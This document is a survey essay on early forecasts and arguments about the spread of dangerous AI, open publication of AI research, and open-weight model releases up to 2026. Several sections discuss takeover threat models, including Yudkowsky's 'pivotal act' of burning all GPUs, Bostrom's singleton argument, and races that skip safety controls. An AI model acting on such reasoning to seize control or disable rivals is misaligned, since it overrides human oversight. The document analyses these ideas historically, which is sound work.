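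In the chapter, Yudkowsky also sorted plans for dealing with dangerous AI by how many people had to cooperate. Some plans need everyone, and he thought these unworkable because a single group could ruin them by refusing. Others need most people. These could succeed if a majority of safe AIs could protect humanity from a few unsafe ones, and if the first AI couldn't do catastrophic damage by itself. The third kind needs only one team with enough talent and money, but it requires that the first AI to pass some critical threshold, if it is safe, can stop dangerous ones from appearing or doing harm. Yudkowsky usually preferred this kind, because he thought raising a hundred million dollars was hard but much easier than changing global politics.

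The chapter forecasts that the barrier to building dangerous AI will fall, but not when it will fall far enough. It deserves only a little credit for anticipating open weights, because cheaper hardware would have lowered the barrier even if every company had kept its models private. Even with cheaper hardware, small groups still cannot train frontier models.

### Published research and stolen models

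*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It deals only with malicious users, leaving out accidents and races between well-meaning competitors, and considers only AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. Its 26 authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who were then at OpenAI and later helped to found Anthropic.

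Brundage and colleagues thought AI spreads quickly because so much of it is software. Attackers might struggle to afford powerful computers or drones, but researchers published their papers openly, often with source code, and others reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. Limiting this spread would be difficult.

One example was spear phishing, in which a criminal studies a victim and then writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This works better than sending everyone the same message, but it takes skilled labour. If AI did the research and writing, more criminals could use the method, each could attack more people, and less wealthy victims would become worth targeting. An attacker might not need to speak the victim's language.

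They also discussed trained models, which makes their report more relevant to open weights than Joy's article or Yudkowsky's chapter. An attacker who broke into an AI system might get the model along with the algorithms. An attacker might also query a model on someone else's server many times and use the outputs to work out its parameters, which distillation does not recover. Workshop participants considered chips that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model without first deleting the original, which could tightly control the total number of copies.

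Brundage and colleagues asked whether companies could reduce misuse by selling access to a model while keeping its technical details secret, as they now do through APIs. They doubted this would keep working as more people acquired the computing power, data and expertise to use AI tools of their own. They also worried that advanced systems might have a "just add your own goals" property, which would let someone with little expertise give a powerful system dangerous goals, either by hacking an existing one or by building a new one. Fine-tuning a downloaded model is an easier way to do something similar.

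Brundage and colleagues expected that attackers could do significantly more harm if the trend towards open access continued for another five years. But they forecast that developers and regulators would increasingly restrict access to powerful AI or prevent its malicious use. They doubted that limits on code would be fully effective, because some people would ignore them and well-resourced attackers could use espionage. The five years ended in February 2023, about when companies began releasing capable weights in earnest. Companies that keep their models on servers do restrict their use, as predicted, but companies that release weights mostly can't.

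### A technology anyone could use

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful), and nobody can put a ball back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesised that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at stopping individuals from causing harm and at cooperating with each other. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

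Bostrom illustrated this by imagining that a nuclear bomb could be made with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, instead of the several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium it actually requires. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have tried to keep the secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why. Bostrom thought the secret would get out whatever Szilard did. Someone who opposed the secrecy would publish it, a disgruntled employee would leak it, spies would carry it abroad, and scientists elsewhere would discover it for themselves.

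Such a technology would be fatal because a few people want to cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom thought it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He estimated that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. We don't know whether a catastrophe would take one such person or many thousands, so he treated the number required as about equally likely to fall in any tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100. On a logarithmic scale, halving covers about three-tenths of one such range. If the uncertainty spans three ranges, halving removes about a tenth of the risk, and if it spans six, about a twentieth.

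The same reasoning applies to the number of people with access to a technology. Cutting that number from ten to five would help little, but raising it from ten to ten million is six tenfold increases. If a model ever became dangerous enough for one user to devastate civilisation, posting its weights could raise the number that much within days.

Bostrom used AI mainly to illustrate a different danger. He listed it among technologies that might tempt powerful states to strike first, and in a note he described a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. This scenario has few competitors, and none of them wants a catastrophe. His easily made bomb is a better comparison for open weights, but applying it to them extends his argument. His discussion of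 DNA synthesis is closer to the choice AI companies face. He suggested that a few closely monitored firms could provide synthesis as a service, so that customers wouldn't own the machines. An API similarly lets customers use a model without having its weights.

Bostrom thought a black ball was possible but did not forecast one. He wrote that arguing for the vulnerable world hypothesis was not his main purpose and that he considered its truth an open question, though he thought it would be unreasonable to be confident it was false. Hanson, an economist, replied in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see anyone produce data showing that small groups could do more and more damage with bombs, germs, hacking or similar means. This is a good objection to the claim that such a trend already exists. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's argument, which requires only one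 bad discovery, with or without a steady trend before it.

### Five more actors in two years

Yudkowsky made a much more specific claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. In item 4, he argued that humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them. He predicted that two years after the leading actor became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.

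After that, he expected still weaker actors, with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power, to reach the same point. An agreement among the strongest actors to hold back would only buy time. Removing the deadline would require stopping progress in both hardware and software worldwide.

Item 4 gives a number and an interval, so the forecast can turn out to be wrong. It can't yet be scored directly, because no actor is known to have an AI that could destroy the world. The exact figures probably deserve little weight, since elsewhere in *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky imagined the next actor arriving after six months, a year, two years or three.

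Yudkowsky was thinking of actors who each build their own AI. His usual example was Facebook AI Research, whose leaders, he complained, openly disdained talk of AGI safety. He imagined it catching up with the leading AI developer and destroying the world six months later. If someone managed to stop it, "some eager open-source collaborative" might do the same a year later. Facebook's parent company, Meta, went on to release the weights of its Llama models. Yudkowsky had therefore named one of the organisations that would matter most for open weights, but his example was about the company carelessly building a dangerous AI and didn't involve it giving the model to other people.

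In item 4 of "AGI Ruin" (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that published algorithms and widely available chips would let five more groups build a dangerous AI. Those groups would still have to train it themselves, which fits his 2008 view that each project would have to do its own learning. By 2022, however, the release of GPT-2 had shown that a laboratory might publish a model that was already trained.

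### Why a short lead makes the first project matter

Yudkowsky concluded that it matters who builds AGI first, even if five more actors are only two years behind. While only one or a few actors have AGI, he argued, they must carry out a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His example was burning all the GPUs, which he did not recommend but used to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He thought that no AI weak enough to be harmless could carry out such an act, so the leader would have to make a very powerful AI safe before others caught up.

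Yudkowsky wrote on his website that the future may depend on the goals of "the first mind smart enough to self-improve". His 2008 preference for plans that need only one team rests on the same idea. The first project matters because others will soon follow, and it may be the only one able to stop them.

Bostrom made the related point that caution by the first developer of a risky technology helps only if a crowd of careless developers doesn't follow, or if somebody has made the world safer in the meantime. Under his hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would be enough, although he did not claim that this would be good overall. Both men treated the expected spread of dangerous technology as a reason to want, or at least consider, a very powerful leader.

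The argument works only if the leader can act before the others catch up. A leader that is two years ahead has time to spare if it needs six months to turn its first dangerous system into one that can safely stop its competitors. If it needs three years, Yudkowsky's five other actors will have had dangerous systems of their own for a year by the time it is ready. The single-project picture therefore depends on a fast takeoff, as in Bostrom's comparison of leads and takeoffs.

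The two expectations also conflict over secrecy. A project that leads because of an insight needs to keep that insight private, but item 4 depends on researchers publishing what they find. If the important algorithms are public, the leader must be ahead for another reason, such as more computing power or a few unpublished final steps.

Warnings about malicious users fit the idea of a single dominant project less well than warnings about careless builders do. Brundage and colleagues described a period in which many people use AI to attack and defend but still need human help. Such a period could last for years before a takeoff, and it would matter a great deal even if one project later overtook everyone. But if AI went from harmless to overwhelming within days, criminals would have little time to use the systems in between, so someone who expects that kind of jump has less reason to worry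 about who can download today's models.

Yudkowsky's interval is the time other groups need to build their own AI. If the leader published its weights, the interval would nearly disappear. If one of the five followers published its weights, everyone with enough hardware would have that follower's system, so there would be more than five followers.

### Giving the model away

Bostrom had an argument that could have led him to expect such a release. In a note to his 2019 paper, he discussed actions that any one of several actors can take alone, such as publishing the design of a nuclear weapon. If each actor has some independent chance of acting, the chance that at least one will do so approaches certainty as their number grows. He called a version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when actors share the same goals but judge the evidence differently, so that the most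 optimistic one decides for everybody.

If n actors each have a probability p of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten companies that each have a 10 per cent chance of publishing, the result is about 65 per cent, and with twenty it is about 88 per cent. Real companies watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but the calculation shows why weights can become public even if most developers prefer to keep theirs private. Bostrom applied the argument to secrets and didn't extend it to trained AI models.

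None of these warnings depends on a company deliberately releasing the weights of a model near the frontier. The writers expected researchers to publish ideas and code, manufacturers to make computers cheaper, and spies or criminals to steal. Brundage and colleagues came closest to anticipating such a release, because they treated the trained model itself as something to control and also saw how strongly the field favoured openness. But the openness they described came mostly from scientists' culture of sharing results, and the writers didn't identify the different reason a company would need to give away an expensive product.

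## The early argument over publishing AI research

Some people proposed giving advanced AI away. From 2008, a small number of researchers, bloggers and company founders argued over whether AI developers should publish their work. They disagreed mainly about whom to trust and how quickly AI would become dangerous. Nearly all of them were thinking of research papers and source code, and few considered whether to release a trained model separately until OpenAI withheld one in 2019.

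### The advocates of open-source AI

Bill Hibbard, who wrote visualisation software at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, feared that a small group could use AI to rule everyone else. In *Open Source AI* (Hibbard, 2008), he asked people to worry about this as well as the more commonly described danger of AI against humanity. He expected machines to outdo people at every job, which would make the machines' owners rich and leave most others unable to earn a living. He argued that the people who design and pay for such machines therefore act on behalf of all humanity, whether or not they want to. Agents who work in secret can serve themselves at the expense of those they represent, and the usual remedy is to make them show what they are doing. Hibbard thought AI developers had to publish their designs as part of this disclosure.

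Hibbard's other main reason for publishing AI designs was that they contain errors. Yudkowsky hoped for a proof that an AI would stay friendly to people however much it changed itself. Hibbard doubted that anyone could prove this, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, where nobody can prove what it will achieve. He thought the next best thing was to let as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws. Even if someone found a proof, he argued, others would need to see it to catch any mistakes.

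He conceded that an open design might help malicious or incompetent people build harmful AIs, but he argued that competent, well-meaning people would build better ones first and use them to stop the harmful ones. He thought there would be plenty of time for this. He expected gradual progress up to human level, and then perhaps years or decades before an intelligence explosion, because a new mind would still have to learn from the world.

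Hibbard also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, although he accepted that secrecy about them had arguably helped humanity. He argued that leaders who hold the secret of the bomb have reasons not to use it, since using it destroys wealth and undermines their legitimacy, while leaders who alone hold advanced AI would become stronger by using it. This is a good argument against leaving AI to a few people. It is less useful for deciding whether to give AI to everyone, because the few people who want destruction for its own sake don't care about wealth or legitimacy.

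Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, were more hesitant, even though they were building an open-source system, OpenCog. They didn't think anyone could guarantee that an AGI would be safe, and they described their preference for open development as an intuition. They distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone. They also thought a closed project offered poor protection, because outsiders could seize it, someone could subvert its leaders, or a member could defect with what they knew.

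The Singularity Institute helped found OpenCog, but Goertzel and Pitt reported that by 2012 it preferred closed development. That fits Yudkowsky's preference for plans that need only one team. Hibbard had already asked whether the institute meant to build an AI that would take control of the world before governments could react.

Goertzel and Pitt recognised that terrorists might "fork" an open project, which means copying its code and developing the copy separately. They took some comfort that terrorists made little use of the large amount of dangerous knowledge that was already public. They thought this was probably because people who join terrorist groups can seldom turn new research into working systems. They admitted that nobody could say how strong this protection was.

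The protection is much weaker when the published material is a trained model that already works. Goertzel and Pitt also imagined volunteers running copies of OpenCog on computers around the world, and worried that some might feed it knowledge meant to corrupt its values. They pointed to networks such as Bitcoin, which keep working properly as long as most participants follow the rules. But one person can fine-tune a private copy of a downloaded model, and a majority who follow the rules cannot overrule that person.

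They described two teams working from separate copies of the same code. One builds a cautious AI to watch over humanity until people understand the technology better, while the other hurries to build an AI that improves itself. This scenario is close to the argument that later dominated the debate, but they didn't treat it as a decisive reason to keep the code private.

None of these advocates forecast that large companies would publish their best systems. Hibbard thought law and public opinion would have to change first. He, Goertzel and Pitt made a recommendation, which earns less credit than a forecast, but they understood better than most that someone might want to give AI away.

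### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the founders' aim that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

Musk and Altman explained their plan for OpenAI to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk thought many AIs were probably better than a few. He argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have far more power than everyone else. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said it would be open source and everyone could use it, not only a company like Google. People who adapted it would not have to share their changes.

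Levy asked whether this would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones. He thought many AIs were far more likely to stop the occasional bad actor than the world was to cope with one AI vastly more powerful than anything else.

Altman's promise, made more than three years before GPT-2, is among the clearest early statements that a laboratory would give the public a highly capable system that people could use. But it was a plan for his own organisation, and OpenAI abandoned it. In a February 2023 manifesto quoted by Chatham House, a British policy institute, the company admitted that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness".

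Altman had also said that OpenAI was free to be open because, unlike Google, it had no shareholders to enrich. Yet Meta, which has shareholders, became one of the best-known publishers of weights. OpenAI's founders were much better at anticipating what someone might release than who would release it and why.

### The careful doctor and the careless one

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected within a week of the announcement. His Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) begins with an invented history in which a group of rich and clever people in the 1920s fear that one country will get the atom bomb and rule the world. They discover that anyone can build a bomb from Model T engine parts, without uranium, but that a mistake in building it usually destroys half the planet. To prevent a monopoly, they send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres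 are destroyed.

Four years later, Bostrom used an easily made bomb to show why dangerous knowledge is hard to keep secret. In Alexander's version, well-meaning people publish the design, without any leak or theft, because they fear what a single owner would do with it. That makes his story a closer match for the deliberate release of weights.

Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about. If anyone could control the first superintelligence, that would already be better than he expected. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because testing takes time. Alexander thought the only hope was for the best researchers to all join Dr. Good and give him a large lead.

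Open publication destroys a careful developer's lead, because the time available for safety work then depends on the most careless person with access to the plans. Suppose Dr. Good discovers the basic principles, posts them online and begins years of safety work. Dr. Amoral downloads the plans, runs them on his supercomputer and has a superintelligence long before Dr. Good is ready.

The argument depends on a hard takeoff (roughly what Bostrom called a fast one) and on AI being difficult to control. Alexander agreed that if AI passed slowly through human level, many similar AIs would probably exist and OpenAI's approach would make the most sense. He had two main reasons to expect a faster takeoff. First, evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. Second, once researchers had the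 basic principles, they might reach and then surpass human intelligence just by simulating more neurons. Tests on an AI as clever as a cow might reveal little about how it would behave later.

He also doubted that openness would bring much benefit. He argued that governments would break up a company that grew too powerful, and he found it odd to fear that only rich people would have AI when software costs almost nothing to copy. Companies and volunteers already competed to offer complicated programs for free, including Google Search and the operating system Linux. Google lets people use its search engine but keeps it on its own servers, whereas anyone can copy and change Linux. Open-weight models resemble Linux in this respect, and his objection to openness applies to them much more than to a free chatbot.

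In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied that a fast takeoff was unlikely. He expected the first human-level AI to need so much computing power that only a few institutions could build it. The first to succeed would already be using its machines fairly efficiently, leaving little room for sudden growth. Open code might help Dr. Amoral, but a project that big would be hard to hide, and governments could stop it if the public demanded transparency.

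Unlike Musk, Hibbard didn't expect openness to give everyone comparable AI. He thought an early leader would earn money from its AI and spend it on a better one, so a few large systems would shape the world. He argued that the public needed to see what those systems were doing. He compared secret AI to Volkswagen's emissions software, which the company could misrepresent because it was a trade secret. He also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good if he worked in secret.

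Hibbard was right that building a leading system would take computing power few institutions have. But his assurance that governments would notice a dangerous project is most convincing when the project has to train its own AI. Someone who downloads a trained model and fine-tunes it needs far less equipment and is much harder to find.

Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, privately accepted much of Alexander's reasoning. In January 2016 he wrote to his co-founders in an email thread that included a link to Alexander's post. He argued that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an enormous amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. He added that as AI came closer, it would "make sense to start being less open". OpenAI published the email in March 2024, and Willison (2024) reproduced part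 of it on his blog.

In a January 2016 email, Ilya Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, which didn't require sharing the science. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while because it helped with recruitment. Only weeks earlier, Sam Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. The public couldn't read the email until 2024, so it doesn't count as a published forecast, but it shows that at least one founder expected early on that OpenAI would publish less as its systems improved.

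### Bostrom's definition, and why companies give things away

Bostrom gave the question its most thorough treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2016 technical report that the journal *Global Policy* published as an article in 2017. He thanked the three founders of the AI company DeepMind in the report for their comments or discussion. He wrote in the article that he knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the issue directly.

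He usually used "openness" to mean putting all relevant source code and platforms in the public domain as soon as practicable, and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He also considered openness about data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and thought each could have different effects. Openness also varies in degree. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published research and some code, but a laboratory could go much further and let outsiders listen to its meetings through webcams.

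Bostrom thought more openness would be good in the near term. Code and ideas are easy to share, so publication lets more people use the best techniques, although much was already public. Over a longer period, companies might invest less in research if they couldn't profit from it. He was therefore unsure whether requiring everyone to be open would speed up progress, but he thought a single laboratory that chose to publish more would probably speed it up somewhat. Despite concerns about weapons, surveillance and lost jobs, he expected faster progress to do more good than harm for some time, for example by reducing the estimated 1.2 million road deaths a year.

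In discussing investment, he also gives reasons for a profit-seeking company to give its work away, which most of the earlier warnings did not. Doing original research keeps a company's staff able to understand and use other people's research. The company can also profit from a new idea before others have time to copy it. Good researchers want to publish because it builds their reputations, so a company that allows it will find hiring easier.

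The most relevant motive for open weights is that a company may own something else that becomes more valuable when people use what it gives away. Bostrom gave the example of a software firm that gives away a program to sell consulting and technical support. An AI company could likewise give away a model and sell the computing power to run it. This explains why a company with no commitment to open science might release an expensive product, and why it might stop once doing so no longer helps its other business.

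Bostrom used these motives to argue that research would continue in a more open world. His paper gave readers in 2017 a good explanation of why a company might give away its most capable systems, though he didn't forecast that companies would do so.

### How openness could make the race more dangerous

Bostrom asked how openness would affect two problems in the long term: how to build AI that does what its designers intend (the control problem), and how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good (the political problem). He thought openness would speed up AI only modestly, so he gave more weight to its effect on competition. When everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them should be close to the leader.

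In a close race, the leader can lose by stopping. Bostrom supposed that developers can finish the controls for an advanced AI only after the rest of it works, and that this takes another six months. A project with a one-year lead can do this work and still finish first, but a project with a two-month lead will finish four months behind a competitor that skips it. With enough competitors, at least one will probably be willing to skip it. Competition did not prevent OpenAI from pausing some of its training in 2026, but Bostrom was concerned with the last stage before superintelligence.

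The leader might also need to accept a less capable system. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a project with a large lead can use the slow version while it looks for a better method or persuades others to cooperate. In a close race, using the slow version could mean losing. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applied similar reasoning to OpenAI. It argued that the laboratory, by sharing its results, made it easier to create more competitors to DeepMind, some of them perhaps less committed to safety.

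Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. But openness also makes a singleton less likely, and he thought that might be catastrophic. If a destructive microbe became cheap to make while protection against it remained very expensive, someone in a world of many independent powers would probably release it eventually, by accident, in a war or for blackmail. If fewer powers had advanced AI, they might find it easier to agree on how to prevent this.

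He was also sceptical of Altman's hope that many AIs would keep each other in check. Being numerous would not by itself make the AIs act in people's interests. He pointed out that rivalry among modern humans did little to help the other human species alive at the time. AIs built from one template might also share the same flaw, and openness makes this more likely because developers can reuse the same code.

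This last point applies even more strongly to open weights. Two laboratories that use the same code may still train different models, but everyone who downloads the same weights starts with the same learned behaviour, including any faults the developer missed. Fine-tuning might remove a fault from some copies and leave it in others.

Bostrom also thought outside experts might help more with safety than with performance, because developers can deceive themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He favoured sharing safety techniques as long as this didn't reveal too much else. His overall judgement was tentative, but he thought the closer race was an important disadvantage of publishing science and code.

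A developer might avoid part of this disadvantage by starting open and closing later. Most of what it publishes early will have spread anyway by the time AI becomes dangerous, so early openness does little harm. But Bostrom noted that if a developer can go back on its openness, nobody can rely on it as a promise to share the benefits. OpenAI later took roughly this path from open to closed, as Sutskever had proposed. A company that publishes weights can also change its policy, but only for future models.

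### A model of secrecy and group size

Openness also affects what kind of project wins. When algorithms are public, computing power matters more, which favours governments and rich companies. But small groups also benefit because they no longer have to discover everything themselves. Bostrom illustrated the benefit to small groups in a note, using a model he called too simple to be realistic.

Suppose that building an AI requires k key ideas, and that each idea occurs to a researcher at a rate of r per year of work. Someone who works alone for y years finds any given idea with probability

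p = 1 − e^(−r × y)

and finds all of them with probability p^k. A group of n researchers who share their ideas only with each other finds any given idea with probability

q = 1 − e^(−r × n × y)

and finds all of them with probability q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed.

Bostrom gave no numbers, so take a rate of 0.01 ideas per researcher-year, a group of 100 people and ten years of work.

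| Ideas needed | Lone researcher succeeds | Group succeeds | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | about 10 times |
| 2 | 0.9% | over 99.9% | about 110 times |
| 3 | 0.09% | over 99.9% | about 1,160 times |

The lone researcher has a reasonable chance of finding one idea but almost no chance of finding three. If everyone publishes, the winner only has to add the last idea to those already shared. Each researcher is about equally likely to do that, so a group of 100 is roughly 100 times as likely as the lone researcher to finish first. The two figures measure slightly different things, success within ten years and who finishes first, but they show why secrecy favours large groups when an AI requires several ideas.

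The effect is easier to see if the group competes with 100 people who each work alone. If success takes three ideas and nobody publishes, there is only about an 8 per cent chance that any of the loners succeeds within ten years, while the group takes less than two years on average. If all 200 people publish everything, one of the loners adds the last idea half the time.

Bostrom concluded that openness would help small groups if AI needed only one more idea and the necessary hardware was already plentiful. If hardware was scarce, openness would instead help those who already had money and power. He didn't know which it would be. Hardware has since become a major barrier to training leading models, so the lone researcher in the example could have all three ideas and still be unable to build the AI.

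### What weights add to code

Bostrom's paper never mentions trained weights, understandably, since most trained models at the time did one narrow task and another well-equipped laboratory could often train its own. He came closest when he suggested that openness in the near term might become a habit, making developers more likely to give away more advanced AI, or at least some components of it, while others such as computing power stayed private. That describes open weights fairly well, but he offered it as a possibility and didn't say what the free components would be.

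In *Clopen AI*, published the same year, Krakovna (2016) distinguished between sharing papers, data and code. She thought papers and data were relatively safe to share because it is hard to reconstruct a program from them. She considered releasing all the code needed to run an AGI "extremely unsafe" because anyone with enough computing power could run it and stopping it would be difficult. As a compromise, she suggested publishing the code that defines an AI's objective but not the code that pursues it.

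Krakovna therefore warned about releasing a working system, which is closer to releasing weights than publishing research is. But her list of technical information doesn't mention weights separately. The code that runs current models is useless without the weights, so developers can publish it without giving away much of the capability. Her warning covers open weights only if "all the code" includes everything the system has learned.

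Publishing a model's weights lets more people use it than publishing only its code and data. Suppose training a model takes 20,000 chips and 100 days, or two million chip-days, while running a copy takes eight chips. Someone with eight chips would need almost 700 years to train the model from the published code and data, but could run it the same day if the developer published the weights. Bostrom expected differences in computing power to keep some developers ahead of others even if they shared everything else. Releasing the weights removes most of the computing barrier for people who only want to run a model.

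Published weights reduce the need for chips much less for someone who wants to train a better model than for someone who only wants to run the existing one. Someone with eight chips has far fewer than the 20,000 the original developer used, and the next model may need more. The weights help a little, because a developer can fine-tune them or train another model on their outputs. This may save a lot of work for a company that already has thousands of chips, but the company still can't train the next leading model from scratch without enough hardware of its own.

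Bostrom's worry about pausing concerns a race to build the first superintelligence, and released weights make that race closer only as far as competitors can build on them. His worry about many independent powers with destructive technology applies more directly, because people who could never have trained a model could download one and use its abilities. Alexander's Dr. Amoral and the unscrupulous person in Sutskever's email both still needed a supercomputer to turn the published plans into an AI.

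### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on its method for training GPT-2 and released a small version of the trained model, but held back the largest one. It had trained GPT-2 on millions of web pages to predict the next word in text, and the largest version could continue a prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. According to Chatham House, OpenAI justified holding it back partly by the risk that people would use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

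OpenAI then released the model in stages, starting with a version with 124 million weights in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Each stage gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to look for misuse before the release of a larger version, which would write more convincingly. This was a new answer to the question Krakovna had raised, because OpenAI had explained how the model worked but was controlling access to its trained weights.

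In August, two graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, showed how limited that control was. They trained their own copy of the largest version with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and posted its weights more than two months before OpenAI released the original. At that price, publishing the method was almost the same as publishing the model. A model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train is much harder to reproduce from a published method, so withholding its weights can delay others for longer.

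When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. This is weak evidence that the release was safe, because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with copies on their own computers. It is also weak evidence about stronger models, because GPT-2 could write passable text but do little else reliably.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publication helps attackers more than defenders. They argued that this depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether there is an effective defence that is practical to put in place. They thought AI researchers had borrowed too much from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders because the software's maker can write a fix and send it to every user.

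Shevlane and Dafoe argued that researchers couldn't assume publishing AI research favours defenders over attackers. If a program writes convincing lies, it exploits a weakness in its readers that nobody can fix with a software update. They didn't conclude that publication always favours attackers.

Their framework is about knowledge, but it also helps explain what is different about weights. Gokaslan and Cohen's copy suggests that determined attackers could have obtained something like GPT-2 without OpenAI's help, which weakens the case for withholding it. Releasing the weights of a model that few organisations can afford to train gives most attackers something they couldn't otherwise get, and using it takes less skill than building a system from a paper. Corrections are also less effective, because attackers can keep the flawed version.

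## Which models were released from 2023 on, and how far they trail the frontier

After GPT-2, OpenAI released no language-model weights for almost six years, but other developers released theirs. In 2022 Meta released OPT with a logbook of its training, and the research collaboration BigScience released BLOOM. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists both among the key open models for research. Open-weight models came into much wider use with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023.

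### From LLaMA to Kimi K3

Meta at first gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them. In early March 2023, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan, making them available to anyone. The copy apparently came from someone Meta had approved, which would make the leak something between theft and publication. In July, Meta let the public download Llama 2. The French company Mistral AI followed with Mistral 7B in September and Mixtral in December.

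These models were well behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched in March 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters, or weights. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark called WeirdML, it was the first open-weight model to reach GPT-4's level, more than a year after GPT-4 came out.

The next gap was shorter. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1-preview, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open-weight model of this kind. Other Chinese companies soon followed, Alibaba with its Qwen3 models in April 2025, and Moonshot AI with Kimi K2 and Z.ai with GLM-4.5 in July. OpenAI returned to open weights that August with gpt-oss.

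Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) described releases that spring from every leading open-weight developer, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, Google's Gemma 4 and Xiaomi's MiMo 2.5. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as the largest Llama 3.1.

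Meta, which had done the most to start the trend of open-weight releases, stopped releasing open weights and later resumed. *Life After Llama* recounts that critics alleged Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark questions, and that Meta then reorganised its AI laboratories. The reorganised laboratories released their first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 with closed weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break with Llama.

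Four months later Meta released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, which can run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. By October Lambert had listed the licence terms of a "Muse Spark Open".

### Measuring the lag

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier depend on which tests are used and what counts as catching up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. The lag is the time since that date.

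The measured lag depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. By this rule, the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. If the open-weight model's score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months.

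Kimi K2.6's estimated lag depends on how uncertainty in the scores is treated. In April 2026 it scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0), which was then eight months old, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was then five months old. On scores alone, K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind. But the uncertainty ranges for K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly overlap, so a rule that resolves that uncertainty in K2.6's favor can produce a shorter lag.

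A rough check favours the stricter figure. Open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the frontier in those months. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point rise takes about seven months.

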